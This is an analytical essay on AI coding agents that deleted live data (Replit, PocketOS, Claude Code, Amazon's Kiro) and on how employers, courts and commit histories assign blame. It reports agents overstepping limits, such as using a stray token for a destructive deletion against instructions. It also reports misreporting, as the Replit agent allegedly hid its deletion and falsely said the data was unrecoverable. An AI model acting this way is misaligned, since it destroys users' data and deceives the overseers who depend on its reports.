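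| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database | PocketOS | Nobody knowingly; the agent found a token that PocketOS had stored | The makers of the agent and the hosting company | The hosting company recovered the data and changed its system |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Deleted 48,218 files | An anonymous developer | Presumably the developer | The agent | Nothing confirmed; the developer deleted the post |
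| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Deleted an edited television season | Unknown | Allegedly the production company | An AI agent | The broadcaster found human error and no AI involvement |

### Replit accepts the blame

Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that also hosts its customers' software. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) recalls the accusation that the agent then tried to cover up the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which was false.

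Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't blame Lemkin. He wrote on X that such a deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. Until then, customers had relied mainly on instructions that the agent could ignore.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X.

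The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, when it had a problem with its login credentials. It looked for another way in and found an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its software, but the token also worked for far more dangerous commands. The agent used it to delete a storage area that held the live data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

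The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same storage area. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies, who were Crane's customers, had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

He blamed Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, whose failures he thought were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He put off the question of how far Anthropic was responsible. He also answered one criticism in advance by saying he had used a top model and given it explicit safety rules.

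The ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, reports that some people on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The agent did find the token, but somebody at PocketOS had left it where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, also questioned that decision. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

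Railway responded four days after Crane's post, according to the ACS. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data, and that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Crane had complained that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

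He also admitted that users had 48 hours to undo a storage deletion made through Railway's website, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company "appears to admit some culpability".

A narrower token might not have saved the database. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists limit which projects they cover but not which commands they allow. An agent with a token meant for changing the live project's domains could presumably still have deleted that project's storage.

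Anyone assigning blame that weekend would have thought three months of bookings were permanently lost, and would have known nothing about the different kinds of token. If Crane had been an employee, his boss might already have fired him.

### The agent's apology

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent began its answer with a rule against guessing, written in capital letters and with a swear word, and admitted breaking it. It said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation. It added that Crane had never asked for a deletion, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing".

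Futurism warned that Crane's account depends heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself and so is "not wholly reliable". A language model can't observe the computation that produced an earlier command. It produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. Here the conversation contained the safety rules, the command that broke them and a question from an angry user, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely reply regardless of what led to the command.

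In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing.

A full session transcript would make parts of the PocketOS apology easy to check, such as whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. Where the transcript and the apology agree, the apology adds no further evidence. The claim that the agent "guessed" is harder to test because it describes a state of mind, if the agent had one. The agent's written reasoning from before the deletion would be better evidence than an answer it gave afterwards, though models don't always write down what drives their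 decisions.

The apology also left out causes that the agent could not have known about, such as the missing delay in Railway's API. A reader who relied on it would blame the model for everything. An apology can also be factually wrong. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone.

An employer investigating a member of staff should give a coding agent's apology very little weight, because a model that apologises readily when a user is upset may apologise just as readily for doing something the user wanted.

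### 48,000 missing files

The September 2026 case rests on a single anonymous Reddit post, which its author later deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, and qualifies it with "allegedly". SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's article, omits that word and presents the claim as fact.

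The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing old stock-options data. This included rebuilding a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent apparently treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also damaged the project's history beyond recovery. It then stopped, admitted what it had done and apologised, according to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026).

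On Reddit, other developers criticised the lack of a backup on another machine. The criticism was fair, but the agent's deletion of the files was a separate failure, and in a company the two would often be the fault of different people. An employee who runs an agent may have no say in how the company backs up its data, yet those backups largely determine whether the company loses an hour or three months of records through her mistake.

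A user may not control which model does the work. In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion. An automatic switch to a lesser model may have contributed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

### Amazon blames "user error"

Lemkin and Crane were founders using another company's product, whereas Amazon both makes the Kiro agent and employs the engineers who were using it when a service was interrupted in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a summary of the report in *The Standard*, a Hong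 Kong newspaper.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the event as very limited, affecting one tool that helps customers track their spending, in one region. It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that a spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change the setting.

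These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Permissions determine what an agent can do, but they don't explain why it deletes a working system. According to The Decoder, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which acknowledges that they were involved. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that no person had made this one.

"User error" also does not identify who made the mistake. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If someone else had set those permissions, the engineer may have had no reason to question them. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS did not require a second person's review at the time. AWS later introduced this requirement for access to production systems, so it evidently saw a gap in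 its own rules as well as a mistake by an engineer.

A senior employee gave the *Financial Times* a different view, quoted in The Stack, saying that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had also made a much narrower denial, saying that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

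Amazon's managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week and tracked who did, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A company that presses its staff to use an agent and also sells it to customers has a strong interest in finding the user at fault, though pressure to use the agent doesn't excuse an engineer who switches off its requests for permission.

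### The television season that AI didn't delete

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. The sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent onto its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports a loss of many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an AI.

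TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said the main problem was a failed backup. Gil reports that by the next day TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". The original footage survived, but the editors had to start again, which delayed the show until 2027.

The claim that AI was responsible persisted despite TV4's finding. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, put that finding directly under the headline but then told readers that an agent had deleted the season. Four days later, Priestley (2026) was still correcting the story in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

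TV4's investigation was quick, and only its conclusion is public. If that conclusion is right, journalists in several countries blamed an AI for something a person had done, before anyone had shown that an agent was on the server. Whoever deleted the files may have had nothing to do with the rumour. The case still shows how little evidence people need to believe that an agent was responsible.

### xAI blames its staff

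In 2025 the AI company xAI twice blamed unauthorised changes by staff for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused xAI's owner, Elon Musk, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone.

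In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions early on May 14 and bypassed the usual review. It didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

If these statements are accurate, the moral crumple zone doesn't describe the employees' position well, because they had written the instructions that the model followed. Users could see the February instruction, so they could confirm what had changed. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of who had changed it and whether anyone had approved. If one employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone, the company was also partly responsible.

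### Threats of dismissal

Coverage of the five incidents mentions no dismissals. The clearest threat of dismissal appears in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, which describes a letter to the writer Cal Newport from a senior engineer in Silicon Valley. The engineer wrote that features he had built with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again.

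The engineer said he had never had such problems before. He explained that an agent's code looks reasonable but can hide serious bugs, and that code you didn't write is hard to understand. So it is easy to skip checking it, especially when everyone is trying to work ten times as fast.

Limited understanding and time pressure both count in his favour. But he also said that the tools "encourage laziness", and he was evidently free to stop relying on them, because he has gone back to writing most of his code by hand. The threat seems to have made him more careful, though he gave up the speed he had gained. A colleague with a quota to meet might not have been able to go back. This is one anonymous engineer's account, and his boss might describe events differently.

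A developer may check an agent's code carefully and still not understand it as well as her employer expects. A reader who commented on Newport's essay had used an agent to fix a difficult bug and then spent several days reviewing its code. The code passed his colleagues' strict review, but he could barely explain the fix to his manager.

Refusing to use an agent can also be risky. In August 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not tried the company's AI coding tools and had no good reason. At a company with such a policy, an engineer could in principle lose her job either for avoiding an agent or for trusting one that caused damage.

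### Who took the blame

Someone blamed the AI in all five incidents, and a human user or worker in all but the Replit incident. Critics faulted the employer in two cases (Amazon and Mastiff) and the agent's maker or the hosting company in two others (Replit and PocketOS). Amazon also made the tool, but is counted here as an employer.

Amazon's case comes closest to a moral crumple zone because the company defended its product by blaming a user, though it didn't name the user and also changed its own rules. PocketOS fits less well because, although Crane didn't control what the agent did with the token, he ran the company and had more say over its tools and safeguards than an ordinary employee would. The television case is almost the reverse, since an AI was briefly blamed for what a person had done.

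Five famous incidents are a badly skewed sample. Deletions get more coverage than subtle bugs, and deletions that someone reverses in ten minutes go unreported. Several of the cases became public because the user posted about them. Two people also posted in July 2026 to complain that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. People who post such complaints usually think the tool was at fault.

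The two founders could speak freely because they had no boss. The Amazon and Mastiff incidents involved employees and reached the press through unnamed sources. In both cases, the company's side blamed human error. That may have been correct both times, and two cases can't establish a pattern. But an employee in Crane's position would probably have risked their job by publishing a post like his, and the public would have read the employer's account first.

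## How can investigators tell sabotage from an AI error?

To avoid punishing or excusing everyone, a company has to estimate the probability that a particular harmful change was deliberate. The calculation shows why blaming the AI is a more convincing excuse for some flaws than for others. Nobody has measured most of the numbers involved, so the ones below are invented unless they come from a named study.

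### Working out the odds

Suppose a company receives one change from a saboteur for every 10,000 from honest developers. The odds that a given change is sabotage are then 1 to 10,000. An investigator examines one change and finds a certain security flaw. A saboteur would leave this flaw with probability 0.5, and an honest developer who writes her own code would leave it with probability 0.001, so the flaw is 500 times more likely if the change is malicious. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the investigator multiplies the original odds by 500 and gets 1 to 20.

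Now suppose the company's developers start using agents that leave the same flaw in 2% of honest changes. The flaw is then only 25 times as likely in a malicious change as in an honest one, and the odds that a flawed change is sabotage are just 1 to 400. Out of 20,000 honest changes, 400 now contain the flaw, up from 20, so the saboteur's change is harder to pick out even though she has done nothing differently.

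The investigator next learns that the employee's behaviour had worried her colleagues. That was true of 80% of the saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' study. If 5% of honest employees also worry their colleagues, such behaviour is 16 times as likely from a saboteur as from an honest employee. The odds of malice then rise to 1 to 25, so she is still almost certainly innocent.

| What the investigator finds | Probability if malicious | Probability if honest | Times likelier under malice | Odds of sabotage |
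|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw, in hand-typed code | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 1 to 20 |
| The flaw, in agent-written code | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 1 to 400 |
| The same, plus worrying behaviour | 0.4 | 0.001 | 400 | 1 to 25 |
| Code that sends money to its author | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |

The excuse fails in the last row. Few saboteurs would put their own bank account in the code, but an honest developer's code would almost never contain theirs, even if an agent wrote it. An agent is very unlikely to produce her account number unless it was in something the agent read.

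How often agents leave the security flaw depends on the model and will change over time. If a newer agent left the flaw in only 1 honest change in 10,000, the odds would be 1 to 2, and an employee who blamed the agent would be worse off than if she had typed the code herself.

If the odds of malice start at 1 to 400, an investigator needs evidence that is 400 times more likely under malice than under error to reach even odds. Three independent clues, each 16 times more likely under malice, would bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favor of malice. But clues are often related. A quarrel with a manager, a formal warning and a bad appraisal may all come from one argument, and multiplying them together would count that argument three times.

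The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows how many saboteurs go undetected. If sabotage were 20 times as common as assumed here, the odds that the flaw in agent-written code was sabotage would again be 1 to 20.

### Transcripts and edits made by hand

The session transcript is usually the best place to start. If it shows that the employee asked for the harmful code, she cannot use "the model wrote it" as an excuse. If it shows that the agent added the code without prompting, or after reading a web page with hidden instructions, it may be strong evidence in her favor.

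The record can't show whether she read the result. It also covers only one tool, and she may have discussed the change elsewhere, perhaps with a chatbot on her own phone. Vague instructions are hard to interpret even when the record is complete, as the human raters in Köbis and colleagues' experiments found.

An investigator can also compare the agent's last version of the code with the version the employee submitted. A harmful line that appears only in the submitted version didn't come from that agent session. In the example above, finding such a line returns the honest error rate to roughly 0.001 and the odds to 1 to 20. But the employee may have made an innocent mistake while editing by hand. Another program may have altered the file, or another person may have used her computer, as the programmer who framed his boss did.

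A missing transcript counts against a suspect only if she deleted it herself, and even then she may have deleted it because she was embarrassed or frightened.

### Running the prompt again

If the transcript is gone and an investigator gives the agent the same task to see whether it repeats the mistake, getting different code proves very little. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different code each time. The company that makes the model may also have updated it since, and the files and web pages that the agent read may have changed.

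Even under perfect conditions, one clean result is very weak evidence that the flaw came from somewhere other than the model. A model that produces the flaw in 2% of attempts will produce safe code in the other 98%. Fifty attempts will all be clean about 36% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). If the model never produces the flaw, all fifty will always be clean. Fifty clean runs are therefore only about 2.7 times likelier if the flaw came from somewhere else, which makes them much weaker evidence than the worrying behaviour that still left odds of 1 to 25.

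A re-run that reproduces the flaw is more useful because it proves that the model can make this mistake without help, though it doesn't prove that the employee failed to notice it. Without the transcript, the investigator may also have only the employee's word for what she asked the model.

### Benefits, logs and behaviour

Tracing who benefited works best for fraud. If the wallet in the cryptocurrency company theft had belonged to the employee, her story about the AI would have been very hard to believe, while a stranger's wallet could also be explained by poisoned training data. But revenge was a motive in most of the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, and someone who only wants to hurt her employer may gain nothing that an investigator can trace. Investigators therefore can't clear a suspect just because she gained nothing, and a benefit doesn't always prove guilt, since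 a faulty discount rule might help every employee who shops at the store.

Access logs can show that an account was on a system at a particular time. They are more informative when an employee later exploits the weakness in the code, because a developer who had honestly overlooked it would have no reason to do so. But the logs don't show who was using the account, and they can rule out other suspects only if they also record those suspects' activity.

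Lawyers in the trial over the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles argued about this kind of gap. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that investigators found more than 1,000 T-Mobile and AT&T users in the wider area, and that only the defendant's phone consistently showed up near the suspected origin. The defence pointed out that investigators had no data from Verizon, which keeps it for a limited time, and that hikers may not carry phones. Similarly, an employer whose logs cover only two of its three systems has no record of who used the third.

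A suspect's behaviour after the damage can be stronger evidence of sabotage than an old grievance, because grievances are more common among innocent people. The US Department of Justice accused Muneeb Akhter, who worked for a government contractor with his twin brother Sohaib, of deleting about 96 databases of government information. It alleged that he asked an AI tool how to clear system logs about one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database. A federal jury later convicted Sohaib on charges relating to the deletions.

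Administrators sometimes clear logs for routine reasons, such as a full disk, so the alleged question would have meant little on an ordinary day. It is damaging because of when it was asked, just as Davis Lu's searches for ways to hide processes were damaging because he had planted harmful code.

### Chatbot logs in the Palisades fire trials

The most prominent test of chatbot logs before a jury so far was a wildfire case. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting a brush fire on January 1, 2025, that smouldered underground for six days and then became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. Investigators searched more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. The lead agent testified that Rinderknecht had used it as a "diary", complaining about the rich and asking why he was angry all the time.

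Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that the chats weren't evidence of the central arson claims, only of Rinderknecht's possible motive, state of mind or intent, Luciano-Adams reports. Some of the most alarming chats came long after the fire. The agent described prompts from the summer of 2025 in which Rinderknecht asked for the address of the head of DoorDash, a delivery company, and wrote that he was going to kill him.

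The first trial ended in June 2026 with a hung jury, split 10 to 2 for acquittal. *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (Ding and Weber, 2026) quotes a juror who voted not guilty as saying there was "just not enough proof". According to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*, a juror also told a local television station that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time. She was angry that prosecutors treated the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. Her objection was partly about base rates, because if millions of people confide in a chatbot, doing so can't identify someone as an arsonist.

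After the mistrial, the law professor Laurie Levenson told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that jurors at a retrial would want "really solid evidence, not just inferences". At the retrial, prosecutors spent less time on Jonathan Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich and more on photographs of his parked car, phone data and camera images that showed when the fire began (ABC News, *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, 2026). They also argued that DNA on a barbecue lighter matched his (Yee, *Palisades Fire Suspect Jonathan Rinderknecht Found Guilty of Starting Deadly Blaze*, 2026).

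On November 20, 2026, the second jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. Prosecutors had again used ChatGPT as evidence, but this time they drew attention to one question. *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (Hall, 2026) reports that while Rinderknecht was calling the emergency services, he asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of ..." Prosecutors said he was creating an alibi.

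It is hard to say how much the chats mattered, because the prosecutors changed several things at once and a different jury heard the case. A juror who had first leaned towards acquittal told reporters that the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's testimony that he had been on the hill, smelled no fire and seen no fireworks.

A man building an alibi might ask the cigarette question, but so might a man who feared he had started a fire by accident. Similarly, an employee whose change has just brought down a payment system might ask a chatbot whether she is responsible for code an AI wrote. A frightened innocent employee has nearly as much reason to ask as a guilty one, so the question should hardly change an investigator's estimate of the odds of sabotage.

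Chat logs may be more useful in a sabotage case than they were in the fire case. Rinderknecht's chats couldn't show him lighting a fire, but a coding agent's transcript can record the harmful act itself and the instruction that led to it. The employee's other chats are more like a diary, and an employer that searches thousands of them will probably find something that sounds bad.

An employee's conversations with a chatbot about an accusation may not be confidential. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect material that a fraud defendant had produced with Claude while preparing his defence.

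### Intent and recklessness in US computer crime law

Even if an investigator can prove what the employee did, whether it was a crime depends largely on her state of mind. The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers more than hacking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* explains. Its rules on damage are in section 1030(a)(5) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which defines damage broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

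| Clause | Access to the computer | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | With or without permission | Intentional, and without authorisation to cause it | 10 years |
| (B) | Intentional and without permission | Reckless | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentional and without permission | None required, but there must be damage and loss | 1 year |

The longer terms for the first two clauses require a serious result, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is one year. Clause (A) carries heavier penalties if someone suffers serious injury or dies.

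This structure protects a careless employee. If she has permission to use the company's systems and submits an agent's harmful code without reading it, clauses (B) and (C) don't apply, because her access was authorised. That leaves clause (A), which requires intent. *Shamrock Foods Co. v. Gast* (2008) interpreted an earlier version of clause (C) the same way, because that clause, unlike other parts of the law, didn't cover people who exceed the access they were given. A dismissed employee who logs back in has much less protection, since she can be guilty under clause (C) even if she didn't mean to cause damage.

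Permission to use a system doesn't excuse sabotaging it, however. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT worker who had sabotaged his employer's network argued that he couldn't have caused damage "without authorization", because his job included deleting files. The appeals court disagreed and upheld his conviction. According to the law firm Fenwick, the ruling covers outsiders, as well as insiders who exceed their permission by causing damage. The court also cited a Senate report that mentioned "malicious insiders".

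Using an agent to do the damage wouldn't excuse her either, because another federal statute treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as though they had committed it themselves. The agent does affect how hard it is to prove that she wanted the result.

The law is less clear when an agent enters a system that the employee had no right to use, like the PocketOS agent that found a token in an unrelated file. Clauses (B) and (C) require the employee to have accessed the system intentionally. A prosecutor would struggle to show this if she neither asked for the access nor expected it. The argument would be stronger if she had watched the agent do it before and let it carry on.

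### Wilful blindness

Some employees will suspect that an agent is doing something harmful and take care not to find out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US courts treat people who deliberately avoid the truth much as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of it but didn't is negligent.

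An employee who approves 4,000 lines of code unread because she has only two hours doesn't meet this standard. She may know that agent-written code often has flaws, but she doesn't think it highly probable that this code will destroy customer records, and she skips the reading because she is short of time, not to avoid the truth. She would come much closer to meeting the standard if a test warned her that a command would probably erase the records and she switched off the test so that she wouldn't see the result.

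Wilful blindness normally substitutes for knowledge, though, and clause (A) requires intent to cause damage. Proof that she avoided the truth could help a prosecutor show she knew what the command would do, but a jury would still have to decide whether she meant to cause damage or just wanted to go home.

### Lower standards for dismissal and civil claims

A criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on this, but if it meant 95% certainty, the odds of malice would have to be 19 to 1. An investigator who started with odds of 1 to 400 would then need evidence 7,600 times more likely under malice than under error. A civil court only has to find malice more likely than not, so evidence just over 400 times more likely under malice would be enough.

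The computer crime law also lets victims sue, usually within two years. An employer suing a current employee for damage under section 1030(a)(5) would still have to prove intent, but only to the civil standard. The law bars claims for negligent software design, so a customer suing over an ordinary bug, whether a person or an agent wrote it, would need another basis, such as a contract.

Dismissal requires even less. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason or none. British law requires more. Since *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), tribunals have asked whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and investigated reasonably. An employer can pass this test and still be wrong about whether the misconduct happened.

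A company that suspects sabotage but can't prove it might dismiss the employee for carelessness, which is much easier to establish. That may be fair if she was careless. But if the company would have kept a well-liked colleague after the same lapse, it is punishing her for the suspected sabotage.

### Blaming the machine in court

No widely reported ruling yet involves an employee accused of sabotage who blamed a coding agent. But courts have heard related excuses in civil cases and mostly rejected them.

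In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested, in the Canadian tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812.

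*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is closer to an employee's situation. Two New York lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT said he hadn't realised it could make cases up. The judge said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help. He found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements after others questioned whether the cases existed. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

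The first mistake was easier to forgive than what followed. The same could apply to a programmer who submits an agent's faulty code. Investigators may learn more about her state of mind from how she responds to the first warning than from the code.

### When the employer has to pay

Employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. If an employee carelessly submits an agent's code and customers lose money, the company normally can't avoid liability by blaming her, and *Moffatt* suggests that it can't do so by blaming the AI either. Deliberate sabotage may be different because, under US law, an employee who acts entirely for her own purposes is usually outside the scope of her job. A victim can still argue that the company was negligent in supervising her or in giving her so much access.

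The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2020. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning and published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He also tried to frame another employee. The court held that Morrisons was not liable for what he did, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job.

These rules can give an employer a financial reason to prefer sabotage as the explanation. The employer may have to pay for an honest mistake with an agent, whereas sabotage may shift some of the blame to the employee. An employer that fears bad publicity may instead prefer to call the incident a mistake.

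The former prosecutor Neama Rahmani told the Daily Journal that Los Angeles and California similarly had "a vested interest" in a conviction in the Palisades case, because it would partly take them "off the hook" in the civil lawsuits against them. Such an interest doesn't make Rinderknecht or an accused employee innocent. But an employer's interest is a good reason for the employee to ask for the logs and transcripts themselves, and for somebody without a stake in the answer to examine them.

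## What should a commit history record about people and agents?

An accused employee can obtain logs and transcripts only if somebody kept them. The commit history usually outlasts both, so it is a natural place to record what an agent did, or at least where to find the evidence. Programmers call this information a provenance record, and it covers who or what produced the code, what instructions they were given and who approved it.

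### What Git stores

Most software projects keep their history in Git. For each commit, Git stores a snapshot of the files, a reference to the previous commit, a message, and two names, each with an email address and a date. One is the author, who wrote the change, and the other is the committer, who added it to the history. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else sent by email.

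Suppose the employee who asked an agent to repair the refund fault is called Ana Berg, and the agent ran on her own computer. Without any special arrangements, the commit would look roughly like this:

```
Author:     Ana Berg <ana@shop>
Committer:  Ana Berg <ana@shop>

Stop paying the same refund twice
```

The agent doesn't appear anywhere in this record. The names are whatever was typed into a setting on Ana's computer, and Git doesn't check them. The dates come from her computer's clock. A hosting service such as GitHub separately records which account uploaded the commit, which is better evidence, but an agent that uses Ana's login will appear there as Ana.

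Git also calculates an identifier for each commit from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it. If someone alters an old commit, even by one letter of the author's name, its identifier changes and so does that of every later commit. Anyone with an earlier copy can then see that somebody rewrote the history, but the identifiers don't show whether the original record was true.

A developer can also sign a commit with a private key, which is a secret file or device that only she should have. The signature proves that someone or something used the key on this exact commit. It doesn't prove that Ana wrote the code, read it or was at her desk. If her key is unlocked while the agent works, the agent's commits can carry her signature too. Signing takes no effort once it is set up, but the company has to issue keys, replace lost ones and cancel those of people who leave.

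### The Linux kernel's labels

Git has no field for AI, so projects that want to record it mostly use trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the commit message. Under the rules that the Linux kernel adopted in early 2026, Ana's commit would have had two:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus
Signed-off-by: Ana Berg <ana@shop>
```

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the Signed-off-by line, in which a contributor certifies that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a human can legally certify this. The contributor must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The sign-off is typed text, not a cryptographic signature. It identifies a person who has agreed to answer for the code, but doesn't record how closely she read it or what she wanted it to do.

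The Assisted-by line disclosed that AI had helped and named the agent and the model's version. The kernel's guide to submitting patches warned that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". But nobody could verify the line. The project's automatic checking script had been rejecting the new label as a faulty email address until the kernel developer Sasha Levin patched the script to accept it. Even then, the script could not check whether the contributor had used that model, or any model.

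On July 1, 2026, Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, proposed replacing the name and version with "LLM", for large language model. In his patch *coding-assistants* (2026), he argued that naming models "provides free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab's reply (2026), gave the more practical reason that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about applying the patch without a clear consensus. The change did go in, and the documentation then asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM", plus any specialised analysis tools.

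If a commit history records only that "an LLM" helped, an investigator can't look up how often that particular model makes the mistake in question, which she needs to know to estimate the odds of sabotage. She also can't re-run the task on the same model, or search the history for other work by a model that turns out to be faulty. Losing the model's name matters less than it might seem, because contributors typed it themselves and could get it wrong, and because a session transcript, if one survives, will normally include it.

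Several developers thought the label left out the more important fact of how the person had used the AI. David Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that without the tag he was "clueless" about whether and how a contributor had used an LLM, and that with it he still didn't know how. Another participant asked how much help required the tag, giving as examples a patch generated from a single prompt and one whose author had carefully reviewed the AI's work. Both patches would have carried the same label, although for anyone assigning blame, the difference between them is close to the difference between carelessness and reasonable care. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding a few words to the label, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and had found it easy to make an agent add them.

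### Why the kernel gave up on Assisted-by

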